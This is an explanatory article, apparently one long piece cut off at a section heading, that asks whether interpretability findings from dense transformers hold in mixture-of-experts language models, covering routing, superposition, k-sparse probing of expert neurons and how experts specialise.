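# Do interpretability findings from dense transformers carry over to mixture-of-experts language models?

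## What a mixture-of-experts layer changes, and what "carrying over" can mean

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer that has many more parameters than it uses on any one token (a word or piece of a word). A dense model uses every feed-forward parameter on every token. An MoE model replaces some or all of its feed-forward layers with sets of parallel networks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few experts for each token. The model can therefore store more without doing more arithmetic per token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the sparsely gated form of the layer, which is now the norm among leading open-weight models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoE the dominant choice for scaling language models and cites Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 among its examples.

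Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network represents, where it represents it, and how that affects the output. Most results on language models come from dense transformers. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, consider it unclear whether those results carry over to MoE models. The answer depends on which parts of the network differ between the two architectures and on what "carry over" means, since people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

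### The parts that stay the same

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave interpretability research this way of describing the architecture. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back:

r(next layer) = r + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

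Attention moves information between positions by giving each token a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's next-token prediction.

In many current models the dense feed-forward layer has this form, where x is its input:

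h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down h

Swish(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. W_gate is part of the feed-forward network, not the router. Each coordinate of h is a neuron. A dense model has a fixed set of neurons and computes a value for each one on every token, so "neuron 1,203 in layer 12" refers to the same object whatever the text.

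An MoE layer replaces only the feed-forward layer. The residual stream, attention and unembedding keep their form and roles. Components still add their updates to the residual stream, so a researcher can still split the final vector into each component's contribution and measure how much it raised a given word's score. The split is also finer, because the update from an MoE layer is itself a sum over experts.

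### From router scores to an output

For an input x, the router computes one score per expert, the router logits. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection) and gives each of them a gate weight g_i derived from the scores. All other experts get a gate weight of zero. The layer's output is

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, usually a feed-forward network of the form given above. The model skips the computation for every expert whose gate weight is zero, and the saving comes from there.

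In a layer with four experts that runs two per token, a token might have router logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. A softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, turns them into probabilities of about 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03. The router keeps experts 1 and 2. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is y = 0.73 E_1(x) + 0.27 E_2(x).

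Expert 3 missed selection by a tenth of a logit. Suppose a slight change earlier in the network raises its score from 0.9 to 1.1. Expert 3 now displaces expert 2, the gate weights become 0.71 and 0.29, and the smaller term of the sum switches abruptly from expert 2's output to expert 3's. In the dense layer above, a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output.

Models differ in how they convert logits to gate weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to the selected logits alone, which gives the same 0.73 and 0.27. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies it to all the experts and does not rescale afterwards, so the gate weights in the example stay at 0.57 and 0.21 and sum to 0.78. The OLMoE team seems to have chosen this for convenience. When a user, sohampnow, asked about it on the model's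 discussion page (*Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?*), the reply was that the team had not tested the alternative and had kept a software library's default.

The gate weights, though, respond differently to unselected experts under the two rules. Suppose the logit of expert 4 rises from −1.0 to 0.8, which is still too low for selection. Under Mixtral's rule the output does not change. Under OLMoE's rule the two gate weights fall to about 0.50 and 0.18, because expert 4 now has a larger share of the probability. The size of the layer's update in OLMoE therefore depends partly on how evenly the router spreads its probability, which is measured by router entropy. A third convention scores each expert with a separate sigmoid instead of a softmax; *Function Over Form* (2026) uses it in test models with 128 experts.

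### Shared experts and load balancing

Some designs add one or more shared experts, which run on every token. A shared expert is meant to hold what all tokens need, so that the routed experts don't each have to keep a copy. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by comparing a layer that routes to 4 of 32 experts with one that has a single shared expert and routes to 3 of the other 31. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They point out that it also cuts the number of possible expert combinations per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. OLMoE has no shared experts for this reason, but among the models that Herbst and colleagues studied, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B has two and GLM-4.7-Flash has one. A shared expert is in effect a small dense layer inside the MoE layer. Because its neurons run on every token, interpretability methods that need a fixed set of neurons apply to it directly.

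Training adds a pressure with no counterpart in a dense model. Left alone, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts. Those experts get the training signal and improve, and the rest stay idle. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this when they trained without a countermeasure: the first layer began by sending every token to one expert, later sent some to a second, and left the others almost unused. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

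L = N Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i the fraction of tokens that reach expert i, and P_i the router probability that expert i receives, taken as a share of the total over the batch. With four experts and one expert per token, the term equals 1 when tokens and probability spread evenly and 4 when a single expert gets everything. The 2017 paper used a different formula for the same purpose, a penalty on the variation in load between experts, and found model quality much worse when it removed its balancing losses altogether.

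The router is therefore trained both to send each token where it will be processed well and to keep all the experts busy. How strongly these goals conflict depends on how much of the training batch the loss is balanced over. If the loss requires balance within each small slice of a batch, a slice that is mostly mathematics has to be spread over all the experts. If it requires balance only over the whole batch, some experts can process most of the mathematics while others process the fiction. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared the two on models of three sizes and found that whole-batch balancing gave both better performance and clearer specialisation by subject. Another method drops the extra loss and adjusts a bias on each expert's score according to how far its load is from the average. In such a model, the raw logits alone do not determine which experts run.

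Two MoE models with the same number of experts may differ in how specialised those experts are because their developers balanced the load across experts differently. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the balancing loss may be one reason earlier work found little evidence of specialisation. A result from one MoE model partly reflects its training recipe, so generalising to MoE models as a class requires studying more than one.

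### A neuron that is sometimes not there

The main change for interpretability is that a neuron inside a routed expert has a value for a token only if the router selects that expert. Three open models that researchers often study show the scale of this change.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 64 | 8 | 128 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 2 | 8 |
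| Shared experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routing sparsity ratio (active ÷ all experts) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Active parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Total parameters | 6.9 billion | 47 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Layers | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Neurons per expert | 1,024 | 14,336 | 768 |

The parameter counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from Qwen's model card for the base model. Each layer has 98,304 expert neurons, and each token passes through 6,144 of them. The token produces no activation in the other 92,160.

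A missing activation is different from an activation of zero. A zero means that the expert ran and the neuron did not respond to the token, which is evidence about what the neuron responds to, whereas a missing activation means only that the router sent the token elsewhere. Researchers who replace missing values with zeros mix the neuron's behaviour with the router's. Dropping those tokens, as Herbst and colleagues do when they test what expert neurons encode, isolates the neuron's behaviour, but only on the tokens that the router sent to its expert. Both choices are defensible, but they answer different questions. Researchers studying dense models don't face this choice.

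The size of an expert, and perhaps its simplicity, depends on the model. Each of the eight experts in a Mixtral layer is a full-size feed-forward block, and two of them run on each token. Whatever makes a dense layer hard to interpret could therefore be present in every Mixtral expert. OLMoE and Qwen3 divide their layers into many more, much smaller experts.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a result from dense models "carries over" may mean that the method still runs on an MoE model and still measures what it measured before. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, runs on the residual stream of an MoE model without any change, because the residual stream is the same kind of object. The second condition is harder to meet. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features to describe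 the activations of two models at once, on a small dense model and a small MoE model. The standard version ran and reported many shared features, but the directions that represented those features in the two models were almost unrelated. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to having trained the models separately from scratch, whereas earlier users of the tool had compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. So routing may not be the cause. But the crosscoder's output looked normal, and only a further check showed that it no longer meant the same thing.

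The claim may instead be that the finding carries over, meaning that the regularity researchers observed in dense models also exists in MoE models. This can be true even if the original method needs rebuilding, but a method that works perfectly on MoE models may also show that the regularity doesn't hold there.

Or the claim may be that the mechanism behind the finding sits in the corresponding part of the network. This claim matters most to anyone who wants to edit, monitor or switch off a mechanism, and it needs the strongest evidence, usually an experiment that removes or replaces that part.

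Massive activations show that some of these claims can hold when others fail. The method and the finding carry over to MoE models, but the location of the source does not. In many language models, a handful of values in the residual stream are up to 100,000 times larger than the others. Researchers detect these massive activations by looking for outliers in the stream between layers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found them in MoE models with the same method. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they came from three experts: number 68 in layer 1, number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3. Removing one of these experts effectively eliminated its contribution to the massive activations. Each is one of 128 in its layer, and a token passes through it only when the router sends it there. By analogy with a dense model, one would have looked for the source in feed-forward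 weights that every token passes through.

That verdict depends on how precisely "location" is defined. If it meant only "somewhere in the early feed-forward layers", the location would carry over as well. Research on dense models often names individual neurons or whole layers. An expert is a unit between those two levels that dense models don't have, so a claim about location needs a stated level of detail before anyone can test it.

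### Why a fair comparison is hard

To show that a finding holds in both architectures, or that it differs because of the architecture, a researcher needs a dense model and an MoE model that are alike in everything else. No such pair exists, because an MoE model's active parameter count is always smaller than its total count. A dense model has only one parameter count, so it can match either of these but not both.

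The OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the dilemma. OLMoE-1B-7B matches the dense OLMo-1B in active parameters and the dense OLMo-7B in total parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 54.1 for OLMoE, 32.1 for OLMo-1B and 54.9 for OLMo-7B. Any difference between the internals of OLMoE and OLMo-1B may therefore come from the gap in capability and have little to do with routing. OLMo-7B is about as capable as OLMoE, but it does several times the computation per token and has 32 layers to OLMoE's 16, so the tenth layer is at a different relative depth in each. The two were also trained on different data and with several different settings.

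Other public pairs are mismatched in other ways. Mixtral has the same architecture as the dense Mistral 7B apart from the experts, which makes the two unusually easy to align layer by layer, but it is larger in both active parameters (13 billion) and total parameters (47 billion). Jiang and colleagues also trained Mixtral on a much larger share of multilingual text. The Qwen3 models are better matched on data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that its dense and MoE models share the same pre-training data and basic architecture, although the Qwen team set the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. The team also reports that the MoE base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times the active parameters. By that estimate, a dense model as capable as Qwen3-30B-A3B would have roughly 16 billion parameters, well above the MoE model's active count and well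 below its total, so matching on ability would lead to a different dense model than matching on either parameter count.

Whether to match models on active or total parameters depends on the question. Active parameters track the computation that a token receives, and total parameters track how much the model can store. For a claim about stored facts, matching on total parameters matters at least as much as matching on active parameters. Either match can be justified for studying superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Where a model family includes a dense model for each match, it is sensible to compare the MoE model with both, as Herbst and colleagues do with the OLMo models. If the MoE model differs from the smaller and the larger dense model in the same direction, size is an unlikely explanation, though differences in training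 data could still be one.

Researchers can remove those differences by training both models themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE model with 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion total, using the same 130 billion tokens and the same settings wherever the architecture allowed. Each dense layer had 8,192 neurons, and each MoE layer ran 8 experts of 1,024 neurons per token, so every token passed through the same number of neurons in both models. Even so, the MoE model reached the dense model's final performance on about a third of the tokens, and the two models still differed in performance after the same amount of training.

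Training a dense model and an MoE model on the same data may not put them on equal terms. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same text. In its largest pair, both models have 998 million active parameters, and the MoE model has 8.5 billion in total. Chaudhari and colleagues matched their two five-layer models on active parameters and data, but trained both for two passes over about a billion tokens, so this effect could have some influence on their comparison. For now, the most closely matched pairs are far smaller than the models people use, and the full-size pairs available for comparison differ in several ways at once.

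## Whether experts pack fewer concepts into each neuron

Most neurons in dense language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning that each is highly active on several unrelated kinds of text. A researcher who sees such a neuron active can't tell from that alone which concept is present. MoE models might plausibly have fewer polysemantic neurons, since each expert processes only part of the text. Herbst and colleagues report that they do, but two properties of their measurement would make expert neurons look less polysemantic than dense ones even if they weren't.

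### How a dense model stores more features than it has dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their network takes in n numbers, each standing for one feature, compresses them into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover the originals:

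h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, using the directions +1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0, because the features interfere. But if each feature is active a tenth of the time, independently of the other, both are active on only 1% of inputs, and the network makes less error overall than if it never stored the second feature.

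Trained networks behaved this way. When features were active all the time, the network kept the m most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important of them. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features this way, however sparse they were.

Superposition and polysemanticity often occur together, but they are different. A layer can represent two features in perpendicular directions, with no interference, and still have two polysemantic neurons if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. The toy study of MoE models measured superposition, while the study of full-size models measured polysemanticity, so support for a claim about one isn't automatically support for a claim about the other.

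### Why routing might relieve the pressure

In a dense model, a neuron uses the same computation on every token. If it represents only one feature that appears once in ten thousand tokens, that computation is wasted on the other 9,999, so it is more efficient for several rare features to share the neuron. In an MoE layer, a neuron uses no computation on tokens that go to other experts, so dedicated neurons for rare features become practical, provided the router sends the right tokens to them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) make this argument in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, a different study from the crosscoder one, and credit its main step to Elhage and colleagues. They add that a feature competes for space only with the other features in its own expert, so the router divides one large storage problem into several smaller ones.

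If the router sends related tokens to the same expert, features become less sparse within that expert. In an expert that mostly receives LaTeX, for example, the features for brackets and subscripts are active much of the time. Less sparse features led to less superposition in the dense toy networks, which also suggests that experts have less superposition.

Each step of this argument has a weak point, however. Neurons are limited as well as computation. A layer of OLMoE has 65,536 expert neurons, and if English, code and mathematics together have more useful features than that, sharing neurons between features still helps. The router also selects whole experts, not individual neurons. All 1,024 neurons of a selected OLMoE expert are computed, so on the tokens it receives, the trade-off between computation and sharing is the same as in a small dense layer. A token also carries many features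 at once, such as its part of speech, language, topic and place in a list, and the few selected experts must handle them all between them. The router can't send each feature to a different specialist unless it selects enough experts.

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that routing can remove superposition entirely in an idealised case. The proof assumes that no input has more than *a* active features and that each expert has at least *a* dimensions. If the model has one expert for every possible combination of *a* features, no expert has to store more features than it has dimensions. This requires 190 experts for 20 features with two active at a time, and about 75 million for 100 features with five active. The proof shows that superposition is avoidable in principle, but not that training avoids it.

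### The toy experiments

Chaudhari and colleagues gave each expert its own matrix W^e with m dimensions. The router selects and weights the experts as Mixtral's does. They first compared a dense network that compressed 20 features into 6 dimensions with an MoE network that had three experts of 2 dimensions each, one of them active per input. The dense network stored 10 features and the MoE network stored 8. Features within an expert sometimes overlapped, but features in different experts could not interfere with each other because the experts don't share a space.

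To measure how much room a feature gets, they used its dimensionality within an expert:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature of length one that overlaps with no other feature has a dimensionality of 1. The two features in the earlier example, which point in opposite directions along one dimension, each have a dimensionality of ½. In both architectures, the dimensionalities of all features added up to roughly the number of available dimensions, so neither architecture left space unused.

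A second measure, features per dimension, indicates superposition when it rises above one. For an MoE network it averages over experts according to how often the router uses them:

(1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W^e‖² / m

where ‖W^e‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions in expert e. Chaudhari and colleagues compared four networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total: a dense one, one with 4 experts of 5 dimensions, one with 10 experts of 2 dimensions and one with 20 experts of 1 dimension. The dense network had the most features per dimension. The figure fell as the number of experts rose, and the MoE networks stayed close to one.

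Part of this drop in superposition reflects features that the MoE networks didn't store. When total size was equal, the dense network reconstructed its input better at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

The measure may also understate superposition when more than one expert runs per input. Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the expert's average gate weight. These are the same when one expert runs. When k experts run, the probabilities sum to k, and the formula's factor of 1/k corrects for this. The gate weights already sum to one, so dividing them by k would make superposition look k times smaller than it is. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran 1, 2 and 5 of them per input, so if the calculation used gate weights, some of the measured decline in superposition with more experts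 comes from the formula. The comparison between the dense network and the 4-expert network is unaffected, because the 4-expert network ran only one expert per input.

The paper concludes that network sparsity, the ratio of active to total experts, describes MoE networks better than feature sparsity does. The experiment above can't show this, because the number and size of the experts changed while the ratio stayed nearly constant, at 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25.

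The ratio did change in a second set of experiments, on phase changes. In dense toy networks, a small change in a feature's sparsity or importance can abruptly change the best solution from ignoring the feature to storing it in superposition or giving it a dimension of its own. Chaudhari and colleagues mapped where these changes occur in networks with two or three features, training ten networks at each setting and keeping the best. With a single expert, which is a dense network, the changes were abrupt, as Elhage and colleagues had found. With two or three experts and one active, they were mostly gradual. One expert often resembled the dense network, while the others had much less superposition. At moderate sparsity, between about 0.5 and 0.7, neighbouring settings gave a mix of different solutions, perhaps because several were about equally good.

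This suggests that an MoE layer is more than a set of small dense networks, since the router changes what each of them learns. It is weaker evidence about the ratio, because each added expert brought new dimensions with it. A network with three features and one dimension per expert had three dimensions in total with three experts, so some of the drop in superposition could come from the added dimensions. No experiment in the paper varies the ratio while holding both the total size and the size of each expert fixed. That would mean changing only k, the number of experts that run, which would also change the computation per input.

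The experts had less superposition, but they still had some. In larger networks, with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, Chaudhari and colleagues counted how many features each expert represented cleanly. With standard initialisation, 461 of 1,000 experts had no such feature and 387 had exactly one. The average was about seven clean representations per network, in networks with 100 dimensions. They also say it is uncertain whether their results transfer to real models, which have attention, correlated features and unknown feature distributions. The hidden layer in their toy model has no activation function, so nothing favours its individual coordinates over other directions, and the experiments can't show whether features line up with neurons.

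### Looking for single-concept neurons in full-size models

Herbst and colleagues took up the question of neurons directly, using k-sparse probing. The method asks how well one can detect a concept from only k neurons. For each neuron j in a layer or expert, it compares the average activation h_j on tokens that have the concept (y = 1) with the average on tokens that don't (y = 0):

a_j = | mean(h_j given y = 1) − mean(h_j given y = 0) |

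It keeps the k neurons with the largest differences and fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability. If the classifier is as accurate with one neuron as with 64, that neuron is dedicated, or nearly dedicated, to the concept. If accuracy rises with k, the concept is spread over many neurons.

They score the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

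F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe with precision 0.9 and recall 0.8 has an F1 of about 0.85, and a perfect probe has 1.

The study covers six dense models and six MoE models, 58 concepts, and values of k from 1 to 64 in powers of two. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and held out a quarter for testing. They fitted a probe in every layer of each dense model and in every expert of each MoE model, and reported the best probe for each concept and k.

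The MoE models scored higher on nearly every concept than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The gap was largest at k = 1, where a single expert neuron often did nearly as well as 64. The paper plots the average scores but doesn't tabulate them. In the plot comparing OLMoE with its dense relatives, the axis is marked from 0.80 to 0.95, so the differences in mean F1 are roughly 0.15 or less. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, the dense model that matches it in total parameters. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the difference comes from sparse routing rather than size.

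Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, with a routing sparsity ratio of 0.25, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, at about 0.06, but still higher than the dense model Herbst and colleagues paired it with. All the curves in this comparison are plotted on an axis from 0.90 to 1.00. The evidence for a trend is thin because Mixtral is the only model at its ratio and the only one they ran with 8-bit weights. They also paired it with Pythia-12B, a considerably different model, rather than Mistral 7B, whose architecture it shares. The preprint called low polysemanticity "a direct result of architectural sparsity", while the conference version claims only that sparsity explains it better than total parameter count alone.

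### The router has already done some of the sorting

Herbst and colleagues probe a dense layer on all 5,000 tokens but probe an expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. Dropping the other tokens is reasonable for describing an expert, but it is a problem for comparing the expert with a dense layer because the two probes no longer do the same task.

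The router's selection of tokens can inflate the F1 score itself. If a share p of the tokens have the concept, a probe that ignores neuron activations and predicts "yes" for every token has precision p, recall 1 and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). On the balanced sample used for a dense layer, its F1 is 0.67. But suppose the concept is "inside a mathematical expression" and the router sends an expert mostly mathematics, so that 90% of its tokens have the concept. The same useless probe now scores 0.95. Its score would be the same at k = 1 and k = 64, and in the study a flat curve like this counts as a sign of monosemantic neurons.

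Herbst and colleagues describe no step that restores the balance after the filter. Choosing the best expert for each concept adds to the problem because it favors experts with a high share of positive tokens. It isn't known how often this happened. It would matter less for a concept such as "adjective" if adjectives are spread over many experts, and more for the LaTeX and code concepts.

The filter also hides missed cases. Suppose an expert contains a neuron that detects nouns perfectly among the tokens it receives, but the router sends it only one noun in eight. The neuron's F1 is 1 within the expert, but across the whole layer, if a missing activation counts as "no", its recall is 0.125 and its F1 is 0.22. Someone who wants to monitor a concept in a running model needs the layer-wide score.

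### The best of a thousand against the best of thirty-two

For each concept, the study reports the best-scoring unit of all those it tried, and an MoE model has far more units to try. The counts below are calculated from the numbers of layers, experts and neurons given in the paper. The last column assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly over the experts.

| Model | Routing sparsity ratio | Probes competing per concept | Neurons in all | Test tokens per probe |
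|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | dense | 16 | 131,072 | 1,250 |
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 352,256 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3,670,016 | about 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 | 4,718,592 | about 78 |

A score from a small test set depends partly on chance, and the highest of many such scores is likely to be inflated by it. The usual safeguard is to select the top scorer on one set of data and measure its score on another. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, and all their reported scores come from the test set, so they appear to have used the same tokens for both selection and scoring.

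If every probe in both models were truly right 95% of the time, the best of 32 dense probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 96%. The best of 1,024 expert probes, each tested on 156 tokens, would very probably make at most one mistake and score above 99%. That is a gap of about three points between equally good models. Real probes differ widely in quality, which leaves less room for luck, so the true distortion is probably smaller. But it could still account for part of the differences the study found, which are at most about 15 points for the OLMo models and 10 points across the routing ratios.

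The distortion would also produce the reported trend towards cleaner neurons with sparser routing, even if routing had no effect on the neurons. As routing gets sparser from Mixtral to OLMoE to Qwen3, the number of competing probes rises and the test sets shrink. The other three MoE models fit the same order if their shared experts count as active.

OLMoE has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, despite having about as many parameters, and more neurons mean more chances that one of them lines up with a given concept. Matching the two models on total parameters doesn't remove this advantage. The advantage is fair if the question is whether a clean neuron for the concept exists somewhere in the model, but it is little evidence about typical neurons. For example, a model with 58 clean neurons and a million badly mixed ones would get a perfect score.

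### A chess experiment without the filter

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, avoided the routing filter by treating the MoE layer as one very wide layer. They joined the neurons of all the experts into one list, multiplied each activation by its expert's gate weight, and entered zero for experts that didn't run. They trained small eight-layer models on chess game transcripts, where the board position supplies a known set of concepts, and analyzed only layer 6. For each board property, they found the neuron that best predicted it, and averaged those neurons' F1 scores.

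A dense model scored 0.356. A standard MoE model with 8 experts, 2 of them active, scored 0.424 with the same number of active parameters. So the MoE model still scores higher when every token is counted. But it had 16,384 neurons, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense layer also raised the score, which reached 0.53 with 8,192 neurons. The two experiments may not be directly comparable, but extra width could plausibly account for the MoE model's whole gain.

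Yang and colleagues also tested two designs that use many very small experts, Monet and PEER. These scored between 0.283 and 0.323, lower than the dense model, so dividing a layer more finely doesn't reliably give cleaner neurons. They suspect the cause is how these designs compute router scores, which ties the experts' scores together. They also point out that routing in a standard MoE model made the layer sparse across experts but not within them. On average, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two active experts had a non-zero value.

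### What would settle it

The most informative control would test the dense model on the same tokens that the router sent to each OLMoE expert. For each expert, one would balance the positive and negative cases among those tokens and fit a k-sparse probe to the dense model at the same relative depth, so that both models had the same number of probes. One would then pick the best probes on one set of tokens and score them on a fresh set. If expert neurons still scored higher at k = 1, the difference would lie in the neurons. If the gap closed, it would have come from the router's sorting of tokens or from the selection of the best probes. A probe that reads only the router logits would show how well routing alone predicts each concept.

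Until someone runs this test, the claim that MoE neurons are less polysemantic is reasonable but unproven. There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that a researcher who knows which expert a token went to can often read off a simple property of the text from a single neuron in some expert. Herbst and colleagues take the separate step of treating whole experts as interpretable units. *RouterInterp* disputes the idea that each expert has one coherent subject and proposes that experts serve several unrelated fine-grained features.

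The study also covers a narrow set of 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concerning LaTeX (such as whether a token is in a numerator), 20 concerning code (such as whether it is in a loop) and 10 concerning the characters in the token (such as whether they are all digits). A grammatical tagger or a text-matching rule can label all of them from the text alone. None involves a model's uncertainty or confidence about its next word, which would have to be labeled from the model's own outputs. The study therefore doesn't show whether the neurons that regulate confidence in dense models have cleaner counterparts inside experts, or any counterparts at all.

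## What an expert specialises in

Because the router switches each expert on or off as a whole, an expert might be a more natural unit to interpret than a neuron or a layer. If each expert had one job that could be described in a sentence, a researcher could understand an MoE layer by reading 64 or 128 labels instead of interpreting tens of thousands of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether experts have such jobs. Some say that experts specialise in subjects, some in particular words or grammatical forms, and some in narrow tasks, while others say that each expert performs a mix of unrelated functions. Still others argue that routing follows from the geometry of the model's internal vectors and need not match any human category.

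### Subjects and words

The idea that experts specialise by subject comes from comparing the share of tokens that each expert receives when a model processes text from different sources. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 as models whose developers found that different domains use markedly different experts. The Mixtral team made a similar comparison on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, but saw no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral is unusual because its developers probably built the experts from a trained dense model.

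In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that runs 4 of 32 experts per token. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If GitHub supplies 10% of all tokens, an expert that gets 10% of its tokens from GitHub has a ratio of 1, and an expert that gets only GitHub tokens has a ratio of 10. Most ratios were close to 1, though a few experts had high ratios for GitHub or ArXiv. The result rules out a layer in which each expert handles different sources. It doesn't rule out moderate specialisation by source, or specialisation in subjects that appear across several sources, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge.

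Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a more radical conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*, that mostly the same experts rank highest across subjects. They compared the highest-ranked experts for nine subject areas of MMLU in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The overlap between two subjects, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. With eight experts per token, two subjects typically share seven or all eight of their top experts. They call the recurring group a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts supply subject knowledge.

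However, by default they recorded the router's scores only at the last token of each question. MMLU prompts usually end with the same few words, so the overlap may largely come from the router treating identical tokens alike. This would also explain how so few experts could dominate even though training pushes the router to spread tokens evenly.

The current token explains a good deal of the routing in OLMoE and much less in gpt-oss-20b. The simplest predictor that Lasy and colleagues tried ignores context and looks up which experts a token most often went to. Averaged over experts, its F1 was 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE and 0.30 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Answering "yes" for every expert would score about 0.22 in both. Context matters more in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about code, and found that gpt-oss-20b used mostly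 the same experts for it in the first layer but increasingly different ones later.

### How to label an expert

Herbst and colleagues consider it incomplete to describe experts by subject or by word. They think an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The task may occur in only one domain, but the expert doesn't represent the whole domain. They labelled experts automatically in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

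Their first step was to find text on which an expert is active. The gate weight looks like the obvious measure, but it shows only how strongly the router chose the expert, and the chosen expert may still output a vector close to zero. Adding up the activations of the expert's neurons doesn't help either, because their effects on the output can cancel. An expert influences the prediction only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so Herbst and colleagues measured that vector's length:

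strength(x) = g_i(x) ‖E_i(x)‖

Suppose an expert has a gate weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.1 on one token, and a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 5 on another. Its strength, the gate weight times the output length, is 0.06 on the first token and 1 on the second. Ranking by gate weight alone would put the first token higher, although the expert changes very little there.

Herbst and colleagues drew one random 32-token sequence from each document in the Pile until they had two million tokens. For each expert, they scored every sequence by its strongest token and kept the top 40. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these sequences and the three tokens that the expert promoted most at its strongest points, and had it write a one-sentence label. They found the promoted tokens by multiplying the expert's output by the unembedding matrix, a shortcut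 known as the logit lens.

The same language model then scored the label by judging whether it fitted the highlighted tokens in 10 of the remaining top sequences and 10 sequences from other experts in the layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. Some roles are very narrow. One OLMoE expert continues chemical word endings such as "-amine", another supplies the jargon of role-playing games, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

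### Checking a label against the output

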